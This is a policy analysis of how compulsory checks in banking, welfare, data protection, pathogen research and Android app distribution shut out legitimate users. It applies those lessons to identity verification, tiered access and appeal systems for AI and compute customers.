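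Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, counted correspondent banking relationships using data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment messages. The number fell by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Regional declines ranged from 12 per cent in North America to 30 per cent in Latin America. Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* gives a later figure of 22 per cent since 2011. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026) puts the fall at about a quarter by 2022 and reports that it slowed through 2024 and 2025.

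Fear of fines only partly explains why banks ended correspondent relationships. In a 2017 survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 per cent of banks gave a change in business strategy as a reason. About a third said that some relationships were no longer profitable, because of the checks they required or for other economic reasons, and about 22 per cent mentioned compliance and reputation. Still, the pattern across countries suggests that the rules mattered. Countries that the FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost at least 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. The rules were partly meant to have this effect, because criminals look for countries with weak controls, but honest exporters in those countries lost the same links.

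Very few countries lost all access to cross-border payments. Rice and von Peter looked at nearly 46,000 pairs of countries and found a direct link in at least 14 per cent of them. Another 74 per cent could send payments through one other country, and 6 per cent through two. Eight destinations could not receive money by any of these routes. Migrants' fees for sending money home still fell in most countries, though generally by less where more correspondent banks had left.

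The damage to individual exporters was much greater. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, summarises a later version of their study. They and their co-authors surveyed banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey to learn which had lost a correspondent and when. They compared exporters whose banks had lost one with similar exporters whose banks had not. Four years after the loss, the affected firms were 19.8 percentage points less likely to be exporting, and their export revenues were 57 per cent lower. Some partly offset this by selling more at home, while many others laid off staff or closed.

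A bank that loses a correspondent might be badly run, and its customers might already have been struggling. Borchert and colleagues checked for this and found that exports had followed similar trends in affected and unaffected places before banks began losing correspondents. Their data named the main bank only for larger firms, which probably cope better, so the effect on the average exporter could be worse. Small and young firms suffered most because they had the most trouble switching banks. The journal version, *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues), also reports that small and medium-sized firms were hit especially hard.

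None of these exporters had failed a check. Most had probably never dealt with the correspondent bank, which had stopped serving their own bank. A small cloud reseller's customers could lose their supplier in the same way, though they could probably replace it more easily than an exporter can replace a bank.

De-risking probably also favoured large banks. Setting up and maintaining a correspondent relationship has high fixed costs, and Borchert and colleagues report that the five largest US banks already held 92 per cent of American trade-finance claims. Rice and von Peter expected banks facing stricter supervision to either expand their correspondent business or leave it, concentrating it in the largest banks. Small compute providers would face a similar choice if the law made every provider investigate its customers.

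### Money-transfer firms and charities

Migrants send most of their money home through money-transfer firms, which need bank accounts of their own. Banks often treat these firms, and charities that send money to poor or unstable countries, as high-risk.

The best figures on both groups come from surveys. The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) draws on answers from transfer firms, banks and governments. Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) covers American charities working abroad, and 305 took part, according to InterAction's *Together Project Advocates for Financial Access*. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* gives the share of these charities that lost accounts. A more recent study of British banks' de-risking included Muslim-led charities,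 according to Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*.

| Survey | Who answered | Trouble with accounts |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 82 money-transfer firms | 28% had lost access to banking, and 45% had agents who had |
| Charity & Security Network | 305 US charities working abroad | 6% had accounts closed, and 10% could not open one |
| Study of British banks (Devex) | Muslim-led charities | 42% lost all banking services, and 68% had difficulty opening accounts |

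Firms and charities that have had trouble are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares may be lower. This may partly explain why the British figures are so much higher than the American ones, though the British study also covered a group whose charities, according to the study, face "structural Islamophobia" from banks.

Banks' reasons for closing accounts had little to do with what their customers had done. In the World Bank's survey, both banks and transfer firms listed profitability, fear of regulators, pressure from correspondent banks, doubts about the firms' procedures, and reputation. Neither group put actual violations by the firms among the top five reasons, and 78 per cent of the firms had no record of sanctions or other enforcement. Only 25 banks replied, too few to represent the industry, but they had no obvious motive to make their own decisions look less justified.

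Closed accounts and blocked transfers often pushed money out of the authorities' sight. Of the 82 transfer firms, about 23 had lost banking access, and about 17 of those stayed in business by going through other transfer firms, moving cash physically or using personal bank accounts. Among the American charities, 42 per cent reported carrying cash when they could not send money in time. The rule was meant to make payments traceable, but it made some honest payments harder to trace, because cash leaves almost no record for investigators to follow.

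The country-level evidence is less clear. Most countries that lost correspondent banks received more money from migrants in 2018 than in 2012. Rice and von Peter think some of this money may have moved to cash networks or cryptocurrencies, but it could also have gone through banks by longer routes.

The delays also caused harm. Two clinics for Syrian refugees closed because money could not reach them, according to Charity & Security Network. An aid worker in the Middle East told Devex that unpaid local suppliers had demanded payment at gunpoint at the charity's offices. American regulators don't regard charities as especially suspect, and recognised in a 2020 statement published by the NCUA, which supervises credit unions, that the vast majority obey the law. But Scott Paul of the charity Oxfam America complained that regulators "impose steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance".

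Banks can also close accounts for reasons that have nothing to do with financial crime. More than 20,000 American consumers had their accounts abruptly closed in the months before June 2026, and experts quoted in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) think the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. If they are right, it is a warning for AI companies that collect identity documents for safety reasons, because a later government may want them to use the documents for something else.

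### What did the rules achieve?

The success of anti-money-laundering rules is usually measured by the share of criminal money that the authorities intercept, and all the estimates are tiny. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, the United Nations put the share at 0.2 per cent worldwide in 2011, and Europol, the EU's police agency, put it at 1.1 per cent in Europe in 2016. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates less than 0.1 per cent. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

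People usually put too much confidence in these numbers. The $3 trillion is a guess, because criminals don't report their finances, and the three estimates of the intercepted share differ by a factor of more than ten. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings can't be definitive. Some of the $300 billion may pay for work banks would do anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

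A larger problem is that the interception rate leaves out deterrence. A drug dealer who can't get money into a bank has to pay someone to hide it, and some people may give up a crime because they couldn't spend the proceeds. On Pol's figures, and counting each dollar of criminal income prevented as worth one dollar, the rules would pay for themselves if they kept criminal income about a tenth lower than it would otherwise be. They would need to prevent less if the crimes did more harm than they earned, as violent crimes often do. The interception rate doesn't show whether the rules come close to this. Borchert and colleagues observe that large fines seem to have prevented sanctions violations since 2014, which hints that fear of punishment works on banks, but fines for money-laundering failures have kept rising.

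Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, are more cautious about the American system. They call it expensive and think it "seems far from effective", but accept that its effects are hard to measure. That seems about right. The rules probably do some good, but nobody can say how much, even after decades of enforcement and spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. AI companies would also find it hard to measure the effects of their checks, because the main benefit would be attacks that never happen.

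### Simplified checks for low-risk customers

The FATF's standards have long let countries permit simplified checks where the risk is low, for example on an account that can hold only a small balance. This could have protected many of the customers that banks dropped, but it seems to have had a limited effect. In February 2025 the FATF strengthened its standards to require countries to encourage simplified checks as well as allow them, which suggests that banks had not been using them freely.

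The World Bank's 2015 survey suggests why simplified checks might not persuade banks to serve low-risk customers. Of the governments that replied, 85 per cent believed that banks could rely on official supervision of transfer firms when deciding whom to serve, but only 48 per cent of the banks agreed. A simplified check costs the bank less, but the bank still pays the fine if a regulator later decides that the customer wasn't low-risk. A lighter check for students and hobbyists who rent chips would have the same weakness unless the law protected providers that used it in good faith.

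Technology has made ordinary checks cheaper too. Rice and von Peter say India's digital identity system has greatly improved how banks check their customers by replacing paper documents. They also mention databases that several banks share, so customers don't have to prove the same facts to each one.

Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reported in September that the Treasury was preparing a rule on how American banks must establish who their customers are and who owns them. The administration had ended most companies' duty to report their owners to the government, so a compute provider that has to find out who owns an American customer will get little help from an official register.

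### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's identity system, Aadhaar, gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. It made opening a bank account easier, but it also made getting food harder for some people.

About 800 million Indians are entitled to subsidised grain from local ration shops, and dealers have long stolen some of it. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, leakage (the share of grain that leaves the government's stores but never reaches households) fell from between 80 and 85 per cent in the 2000s to about 20 per cent by early 2017. The state then wanted customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint at the shop.

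Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the introduction of the fingerprint check in an area with about 15 million recipients. The state introduced it first in 87 of 132 sub-districts, chosen at random, and later in the other 45. Comparing the two groups in early 2017 gives a good measure of the check's own effect. It did not reduce leakage. Collecting rations became slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less.

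The fingerprint check failed to reduce theft because few thieves were pretending to be someone else. At most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake. Dealers mostly stole by giving real customers less than their full ration, which a fingerprint can't prevent, or by recording sales that never took place. Similarly, an AI company's passport check can't stop someone who misuses a model under their own name.

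In 2017 the state also cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached, calling them fake. The totals it gave at different times ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, an Ideas for India article by the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors, uses the experiment's survey to show that most of the cards belonged to real households. These households tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than other cardholders, and the state did not tell them that it had cancelled their cards. According to the article, one card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died that September after prolonged hunger.

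The fall in leakage came with a third step, called reconciliation, in July 2017. If a shop received 20 kilograms of rice for a woman who didn't collect it, the state used the fingerprint records to identify the uncollected rice and sent the dealer 20 kilograms less the next month. The state also applied this rule to grain left over from earlier months. On paper, the average dealer in the first 87 sub-districts was holding more than seven tonnes of undistributed grain, but many had already disposed of some or all of it. Deliveries there fell by about 38 per cent. Some dealers made up the difference from their stocks, and others gave their customers less grain.

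In the first month, the number of people who received nothing rose by 1.6 million, or 13 per cent of the recipients in those areas. Over the whole period, about 49 per cent of the grain that the state held back would otherwise have reached households. The state dropped reconciliation within four months because dealers and households complained, but it tried again in August 2018. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost benefits at some point.

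Drèze and co-authors object to the first half of that conclusion. The fall in leakage comes from comparing the months before and after reconciliation, not from the random assignment, and it had largely faded within three months. They think the state was mostly recovering grain that dealers had stolen earlier, at the expense of households that had nothing to do with the theft. Muralidharan and colleagues believe reconciliation could have worked without hurting recipients if the state had not tried to recover grain that went missing before it began. The other 45 sub-districts offer some support for this, since fingerprint records there went back only two months and the disruption was less serious. But Drèze and co-authors call the projection speculative and add that smartcards could have produced the same records without fingerprint matching. Both sides accept the finding from the random assignment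 that the fingerprint check by itself made some honest people worse off and did not reduce theft.

The experiment is better evidence than anything available on AI checks, but the people it studied were in a much weaker position than most AI users. A family in Jharkhand had nowhere else to get subsidised rice, and missing a month's ration could mean going hungry. A developer refused by one AI company can usually switch to a rival or an open-weight model, though the replacement may be worse and switching takes time. Bank customers are somewhere in between, since another bank may accept them, but it has the same regulators and may refuse them for the same reasons.

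Abusers can use the same alternatives that protect honest developers. A thief in Jharkhand could get subsidised grain only through the ration system, but someone banned by an AI company for writing malware can download an open-weight model as easily as a student can. For tasks that open models already do well, a check on AI customers would do less harm than the fingerprint machines did, but would also be less likely to stop anyone.

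## What did compulsory compliance do to small firms and research labs in other fields?

A small firm or laboratory facing a new rule can hire help, hand the regulated work to a larger organisation, switch to work that the rule doesn't cover, or close. The EU's data-protection law, American controls on dangerous pathogens and Google's new checks on Android developers have all forced small organisations to make this choice. The pathogen controls are the closest case for academics, because universities had to register and the FBI had to clear each researcher.

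### Websites and their small suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU. These organisations need a legal basis for using the data, must keep it secure and must respond to people who ask to see or delete it. Fines for serious violations can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law requires no licence or identity check, so it resembles the paperwork duties in the EU's AI Act more than OpenAI's document check.

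Small firms lost business because of compulsory compliance, often when their own customers dropped them. A news site typically relies on outside vendors to sell its advertising space, load videos and measure its audience. Many of these vendors receive data about the site's visitors, so a vendor's mistake can get the site into legal trouble.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracks which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. In the first week, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent.

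Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. If three vendors are used on 600, 200 and 200 websites, their shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and the measure is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If the large vendor then loses 20 sites and each small one loses 65, total use falls by 15 per cent, but the large vendor's share grows to 68 per cent and the measure rises by 17 per cent, to about 0.52.

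In slides from 2020, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg gave several reasons why privacy rules might favour large vendors. Large firms have economies of scale and more resources for compliance, and websites may think their products are better. The last reason doesn't depend on what the law requires of vendors, since a site that wants fewer vendors will keep the most useful ones, even if the small ones handle data just as carefully. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* names Google and Facebook as the winners.

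The published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though they persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Perhaps websites panicked in May and relaxed once they saw that regulators were not fining sites like theirs. Banks, by contrast, faced repeated, enormous fines after 2012.

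The recovery may also hide some failures, because the study counted vendors on websites and did not track their profits or closures. If one small vendor went out of business in the summer of 2018 and another took its place by December, the market would look as competitive as before.

The law's estimated cost to firms is fairly small on average. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, summarise two economic studies from 2024. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored 26 per cent less data but that their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. If a firm spends 2 per cent of its budget on data and the law makes data 20 per cent more expensive, its total costs rise by 0.4 per cent. The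 same increase would raise total costs by 8 per cent for a start-up that spends 40 per cent of its budget on data.

Averages are therefore a poor guide to the effects on the firms most likely to suffer. For Darapaneni and colleagues, the most robust finding in this research is that small firms bore the cost while large ones benefited from market concentration. They attribute this to the law giving every firm the same duties.

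The GDPR's exemption for small firms is nearly useless. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees need not keep detailed records of how they use personal data, unless the use is risky, involves sensitive data or is more than occasional. A firm that pays staff every month or keeps a customer list uses personal data more than occasionally, so even a five-person company usually has to keep at least some of the records.

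### Laboratories that kept anthrax

In the autumn of 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the American post. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which barred certain people from handling dangerous pathogens, and then a 2002 law that required laboratories to register. The rules cover "select agents", which include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola, and toxins such as ricin.

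A university that wants to work with a select agent must tell the government which agents it will hold, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what purpose. It must also appoint a "responsible official" who is accountable for compliance. The FBI checks each person's records, and inspectors visit before the government issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years.

The law bars "restricted persons" from working with the pathogen, whatever their purpose. They include people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and citizens of states the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they have a green card. An Iranian doctoral student on a student visa therefore can't work with live anthrax, even on a vaccine. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2005), commenters objected that the list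 also covered people whom the armed forces had dishonourably discharged for being gay. Health officials replied that Congress had written the list and they could not make exceptions. A barred person can appeal only on the ground that the government has its facts wrong.

Very few people fail this check. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully, while the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, or about 234 for every refusal. But the list of restricted persons is public, and a professor is unlikely to submit the name of a student who is on it, so the true number of people shut out is higher.

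### Who registered and who gave up

Before the rules took effect, a government committee counted 1,653 laboratories that held listed agents. It expected each to spend between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year (Brickley, *Sweeping controls on select agents*). By 2005 only 350 organisations had registered, 105 of them universities. Most of the gap arose because the early count included users of Botox and others whom the rules did not cover.

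However, some of the missing organisations had left the field. About 200 destroyed their stocks or gave them to another laboratory instead of registering. If all of them would otherwise have had to register, 36 per cent of the affected organisations gave up their stocks at the start.

Health officials thought that most had done so for harmless reasons. Some researchers had finished their projects, some universities had moved the work to fewer sites, and some hospitals had used the pathogens only to test their equipment and could switch to others. The officials also expected other universities to take over any research that stopped. Their account is plausible, but they were defending their own agency's rule and relied on their experience of registration rather than a survey. A commenter had warned that smaller organisations might find the requirements too expensive and give up the work.

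The Federal Register estimated the annual cost of compliance at $15,300 to $170,000 for each facility that stayed, with a total of $16 million, or about $46,000 for the average organisation. Universities reported much higher first-year costs of $1 million to $4 million, though officials pointed out that the $4 million came from a state system with ten schools. Another university put its one-time cost above $1 million, about 40 per cent more than the government's model facility, but officials said it had given too little detail for them to check the figure.

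Much of this money went on things every laboratory needs, such as alarms, electronic locks, cameras and a record-keeping system, but laboratories with more people and pathogens need more of them. The number of people with access ranged from about five at small facilities to more than 100 at some large ones. If the cheapest facility had five people and the most expensive had 100, the annual cost would have been $3,060 per person at the small one and $1,700 at the large one. That is a smaller disadvantage than in the earlier example of two compute providers, though the published figures don't show whether cost followed size this closely.

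Officials removed some of the burden after hearing from universities. They let one certificate cover a group of buildings if the responsible official could supervise them all, and stopped requiring laboratories to log when people left a room. They also dropped a requirement that could have forced scientists to get approval whenever they changed an experimental protocol. They did not offer money for compliance.

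Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories make heavy use of an exemption that lets them test samples without registering. If they find a select agent, they must report it and then destroy it, send it to a registered laboratory or register. In 2024 unregistered laboratories sent in 23 per cent of the reports that the human-disease regulator received, or about 320. The exemption carries a risk, because these laboratories often don't know what is in a sample until someone has handled it. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after an accidental release that year, 876 were from unregistered organisations, and none of them fell ill.

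### Waiting for clearance

In October 2003, the American Society for Microbiology asked for more time because the government's vetting of researchers was behind schedule, according to The Scientist's *'Select agent' clearances delayed*. Researchers without clearance would have had to stop work three weeks later. Commenters wanted researchers who had waited more than ten working days to be allowed to continue under supervision. Officials refused because the law allowed no access before clearance, and they set no time limit for their own decisions.

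New laboratories can still wait years for approval. The Federal Select Agent Program had 15 applications under review in 2024, only three of which had arrived that year. It approved seven, including one from 2019. Two applicants withdrew, one after waiting since 2019, and six were still waiting at the end of the year. A start-up usually can't keep an application open for five years, as a university can. Applicants may have caused some of the delay themselves, for example if they were still building the laboratory.

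The number of registered organisations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and 105 withdrew in that time. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Universities' share has held steady since 2015, at 36 per cent in 2024, so universities have not been leaving faster than companies or government laboratories. The annual report doesn't break these figures down by the size of the organisation, so small universities may have left while large ones stayed.

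### Fewer papers for the money

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. For comparison, they also examined research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the select agent list.

Research on anthrax and Ebola increased after 2002, with more scientists publishing, more papers and more collaboration between organisations. But each paper cost far more. Scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002, and three afterwards (The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). For Ebola the number fell from 14 to six, according to Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Moseman reports in Discover magazine that the figures for the comparison bacterium did not change.

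The rules probably explain only part of this. The government also increased funding for research on these pathogens, and a rapid increase often goes into buildings, equipment and new staff before it produces papers. Suppose funding rose from $5 million to $50 million a year and papers from 85 to 150. Papers per million dollars would fall from 17 to three even though the field was publishing nearly twice as much. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the two causes if research on it had neither the new rules nor a similar increase in funding.

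Dias and colleagues also found that authors entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Paperwork may have driven people away, or the new money may have attracted scientists who published once and moved on.

American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but fewer on anthrax research that did not require possessing live, virulent bacteria. This drop is puzzling because the rules should have affected that work least. One explanation is that universities over-complied by avoiding foreign partners on anything to do with anthrax, but the study doesn't test this.

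Several commenters had predicted that fewer institutions would do the research, but Dias and colleagues found that it did not become centralised around a few of them. This is the best evidence in any of these fields against the fear of concentration, but it covers only the first years, when funding was generous. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, cites the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman, who argue that the rules may hinder research on treatments and vaccines and so leave society more vulnerable to the diseases.

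An AI researcher would probably not get extra money to cover a new check. If the check doubled the cost of a paper and the grant stayed the same, the researcher would publish half as much. Only a very expensive check would have that effect, and a passport check costs far less. The security that Anthropic requires for its higher cybersecurity tiers, with company-controlled devices and background checks, is a closer comparison.

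### Checking everyone who makes an Android app

Registering a few hundred laboratories is manageable when inspectors can visit them. Android has a vast number of developers, many of them working alone. Android users have always been able to install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading), and the developers of those apps did not have to tell Google who they were.

In August 2025 Google announced that this would change. According to the campaign Keep Android Open, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide government identification, list the identifiers of all current and future apps, and upload evidence of their signing key. The key lets a phone confirm that an update comes from the same developer as the original app. Together these requirements link every app to a person or organisation that Google can identify.

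Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for users in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. They can now install apps from participating stores on certified Android devices only if the developer is verified, according to Keverenge (2026), *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. The rule depends on the user's location, so a programmer in Nigeria with customers in Brazil also has to register. It will expand worldwide from January 2027 and will cover every source of apps, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

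Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the "advanced flow", which is deliberately slower, so Keep Android Open overstates the case when it says that Google will block apps on every device with "no opt-out". But the exemption helps users more than developers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people want a hobbyist's app and 950 of them give up because of the phone's warnings and delays. The hobbyist can still publish the app but has lost 95 per cent of its audience. The actual loss will depend on how much trouble the advanced flow turns out to be.

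F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, has called the rule an "existential threat", according to the campaign. Many open-source apps are made by volunteers with no company behind them, so one volunteer would presumably have to register in their own name and take responsibility for everyone's work. Some authors will not want to do this for an app that earns nothing. Others have stopped updating apps that still work well, and nobody may bother to register those. A store can replace a few missing apps, but it has little to offer if a large share of its authors never register.

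For a developer who has a passport or identity card, registration is probably a small task, and a much smaller burden than installing a laboratory alarm system. It is more likely to exclude people who have no accepted document or have a good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone who writes an app for avoiding government censorship.

The rule has been in force for just over two months in four countries, too short a time to tell how many small developers have registered, given up or sent their users to the advanced flow. The launch countries are worth watching because three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, are middle-income countries with many small developers.

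### Leaving, merging and adapting

| | EU data protection | US pathogen controls | Android verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs that don't shrink with size | Legal advice, records, procedures for handling requests | Security equipment, a responsible official, inventories | A fee, an identity document, registration of apps and keys |
| Main exemption or way round | Lighter record-keeping below 250 employees, which rarely applies | Testing samples without registering, which is common | The advanced flow, with use so far unknown |
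| What small organisations did | Lost customers, and as a group mostly recovered within months | About 200 gave up their stocks, and others moved the work to fewer sites | Too early to say |
| Weakness of the evidence | Counts vendors on websites, not closures | The regulator judged why laboratories left, and funding rose at the same time | Two months in four countries |

Merging was mainly an option for organisations that were already part of a larger one. A university could move its pathogen work from three campuses to one and keep its scientists. The small web vendors had no parent organisation to take over their compliance, and their customers did without them or kept a rival vendor. A university's AI researchers could share one approved account or laboratory, but a two-person company would have to find a partner and give up some independence.

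Adapting worked best where a substitute was available. The hospitals that had used dangerous pathogens to check their equipment could switch to harmless ones and lost almost nothing, but scientists who studied anthrax itself had no substitute. In AI, researchers who study how a particular restricted model fails would be in the same position.

Some losses were also easier to reverse than others. Websites dropped vendors within a week and then took many back, since adding a vendor again takes little effort. A laboratory that has destroyed its samples must apply for a new certificate, pass another inspection and obtain the pathogens from somebody else, so few are likely to return even if the rules become easier. Most AI developers could return easily if companies let them, since reopening an account takes minutes. It would be harder for a small compute provider that has sold its chips or a student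 who has chosen another field.

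## Which designs would shut out fewer legitimate users?

Most developers who fail an AI company's check could be back at work within minutes if the company let them try again. But a retry helps only people the check wrongly rejected, not those whose cards aren't accepted, who can't afford the paperwork, who never apply, or whom a cautious provider would rather not serve. Those people need other remedies, most of which also make abuse slightly easier.

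### Checks that tighten as the risk rises

The simplest way to reject fewer honest people is to check fewer people. The earlier example had 10,000 applicants, 50 of them abusers, and a check that wrongly refused 1,045 people and stopped 40 abusers. Suppose the company checked only the 1,000 applicants who wanted its riskiest features, including 40 of the 50 abusers. It would wrongly refuse about 101 people and stop 32 abusers, which is about three honest people refused for each abuser stopped, instead of 26. Eight more abusers would get in, but only to features the company considers fairly safe.

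NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* in 2026. The framework grades AI tools that design proteins or genomes by their risk and by how people access them.

| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
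| Medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The API column has looser checks because the host can monitor use and keep safeguards on, whereas anyone who downloads the full model can remove them. An API also suits people who lack the chips or skill to run a model themselves. A student in Dhaka might therefore gain more from a hosted tool with no identity check than from a free download.

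The framework is based on interviews and a workshop rather than a trial. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans a similar system for its pandemic-preparedness platform, and the cybersecurity tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic already work roughly this way. For identity checks in general, Temoshok and colleagues define three levels, of which the lowest requires one piece of evidence and no face comparison, and the highest requires an in-person visit.

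Someone has to decide how risky each tool is, but NTI concedes that many developers lack the expertise and money for a full assessment. A nervous developer will probably overstate its tool's risk. Like simplified bank checks, lighter verification tiers would need legal protection for providers that apply them in good faith.

Compute thresholds apply the same remedy to cloud customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* to check only workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so they expect little effect on competition. They think providers could probably tell from technical data they already hold whether a customer is training a model.

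A customer could get round a threshold by splitting a project across accounts. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so it would take 100 accounts for each to look like an ordinary start-up spending $140,000. Chips in one training run have to exchange data constantly, which makes splitting it awkward but not impossible. To catch this, the provider must know that the accounts belong together, and the exemption removes the identity check that would have revealed it. Shared payment details would expose careless customers, but a more careful one would have to set up many companies, which takes time and leaves records.

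A customer might stop at 99 per cent of a published threshold and lose almost no capability. The US government avoids this by keeping its cyber threshold secret, but then no small lab can be sure it is exempt. Random inspections of customers just below a public threshold seem better, because a university group at a hundredth of the threshold would know it was exempt. Heim and colleagues point out that existing rules lack effective spot checks of this kind.

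### A second way to prove identity

Temoshok and colleagues recommend that identity services offer more than one route, and describe three for their middle level of assurance. In the first, software compares the applicant's face with the document. In the second, a trained person makes that comparison, in person or on a video call, or the service posts a code to an address it has confirmed. In the third, the applicant uses a digital document. Offering several routes helps people whom face-matching software rejects, and accepting more kinds of document helps people whose card is not on the approved list.

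Trusted referees can also help an applicant who has moved house or changed name. Another person may vouch for an applicant who lacks documents, as long as the person vouching has passed an equally strict check. The service may give people who can't finish in one sitting a printed code to resume later. This would have helped many of the developers whose Persona sessions expired.

Referees are expensive, because the service has to train and certify them and retest them every year on comparing faces. Fraudsters can also bribe or fool them. ID.me, a company that sells identity checks, argued in comments to NIST that the selfie with a liveness test is the critical step against mass fraud, and that referees should work only on premises and devices that the service controls. ID.me has a commercial interest in selfies, but it is right about scale, because one thief can send thousands of forged applications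 to software but can't sit through thousands of video calls. A video call therefore keeps most of a selfie's protection, while a code sent by post keeps less because a fraudster can rent addresses.

### Reasons, retries and appeals

The forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a security researcher who passed Persona's check but was still refused access to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The message said that either OpenAI couldn't verify the researcher's identity or the account was ineligible, and the researcher could do something about only one of those problems. Support staff had no way to pass the case on. Anthropic's programme had verified the same person immediately. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among the factors the company weighs, so "ineligible" could refer to any of several factors.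 If the message had named the factor, the researcher would have known whether to try again.

An appeal's value depends on how many honest people use it and how many abusers it lets back in. Suppose that, in the earlier example, everyone who is refused appeals, and reviewers restore 80 per cent of the honest people and none of the abusers. The number of legitimate people refused falls from 1,045 to 209, or about five for each abuser stopped. The table varies both assumptions.

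| Honest people restored | Abusers let back in | Honest people still refused | Abusers still stopped | Refused per abuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,045 | 40 | 26 |
| 80% | 0 | 209 | 40 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 209 | 36 | 6 |
| 80% | 20 | 209 | 20 | 10 |
| 40% | 0 | 627 | 40 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 627 | 30 | 21 |
| 11% | 0 | 930 | 40 | 23 |

The ratio improves whenever appeals restore a larger share of the honest people than of the abusers. Even reviewers who approve half the abusers can improve it a lot. But the ratio leaves out the harm those abusers do. In the fourth row, the appeal restores 836 honest people and 20 abusers, or 42 to one. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant $2,000, as assumed earlier, the appeal is worth having unless the average restored abuser would do more than about $84,000 of harm. That favours generous appeals for ordinary models and strict ones for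 anything that could help make a pathogen.

The 80 per cent is a guess. The 11 per cent in the last row is closer to a real figure, though for a different kind of decision. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the appeals. The share was about 4 per cent in its report for late 2024 and about 3 per cent in its reports for early and late 2025. Anthropic had banned these people for apparently breaking its rules, and many presumably had. Among people who failed a photograph check, a much larger share would deserve to win their appeals.

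Only about 3.5 per cent of the accounts banned in early 2026 led to an appeal. Many of them probably belonged to people who open accounts in bulk and replaced them instead of appealing, so honest users probably appeal more often than that. But if half of the honest users who are banned appeal, and 80 per cent of those get their accounts back, only 40 per cent of honest users regain access (the 40 per cent row). Fewer would if the appeal form were hard to find.

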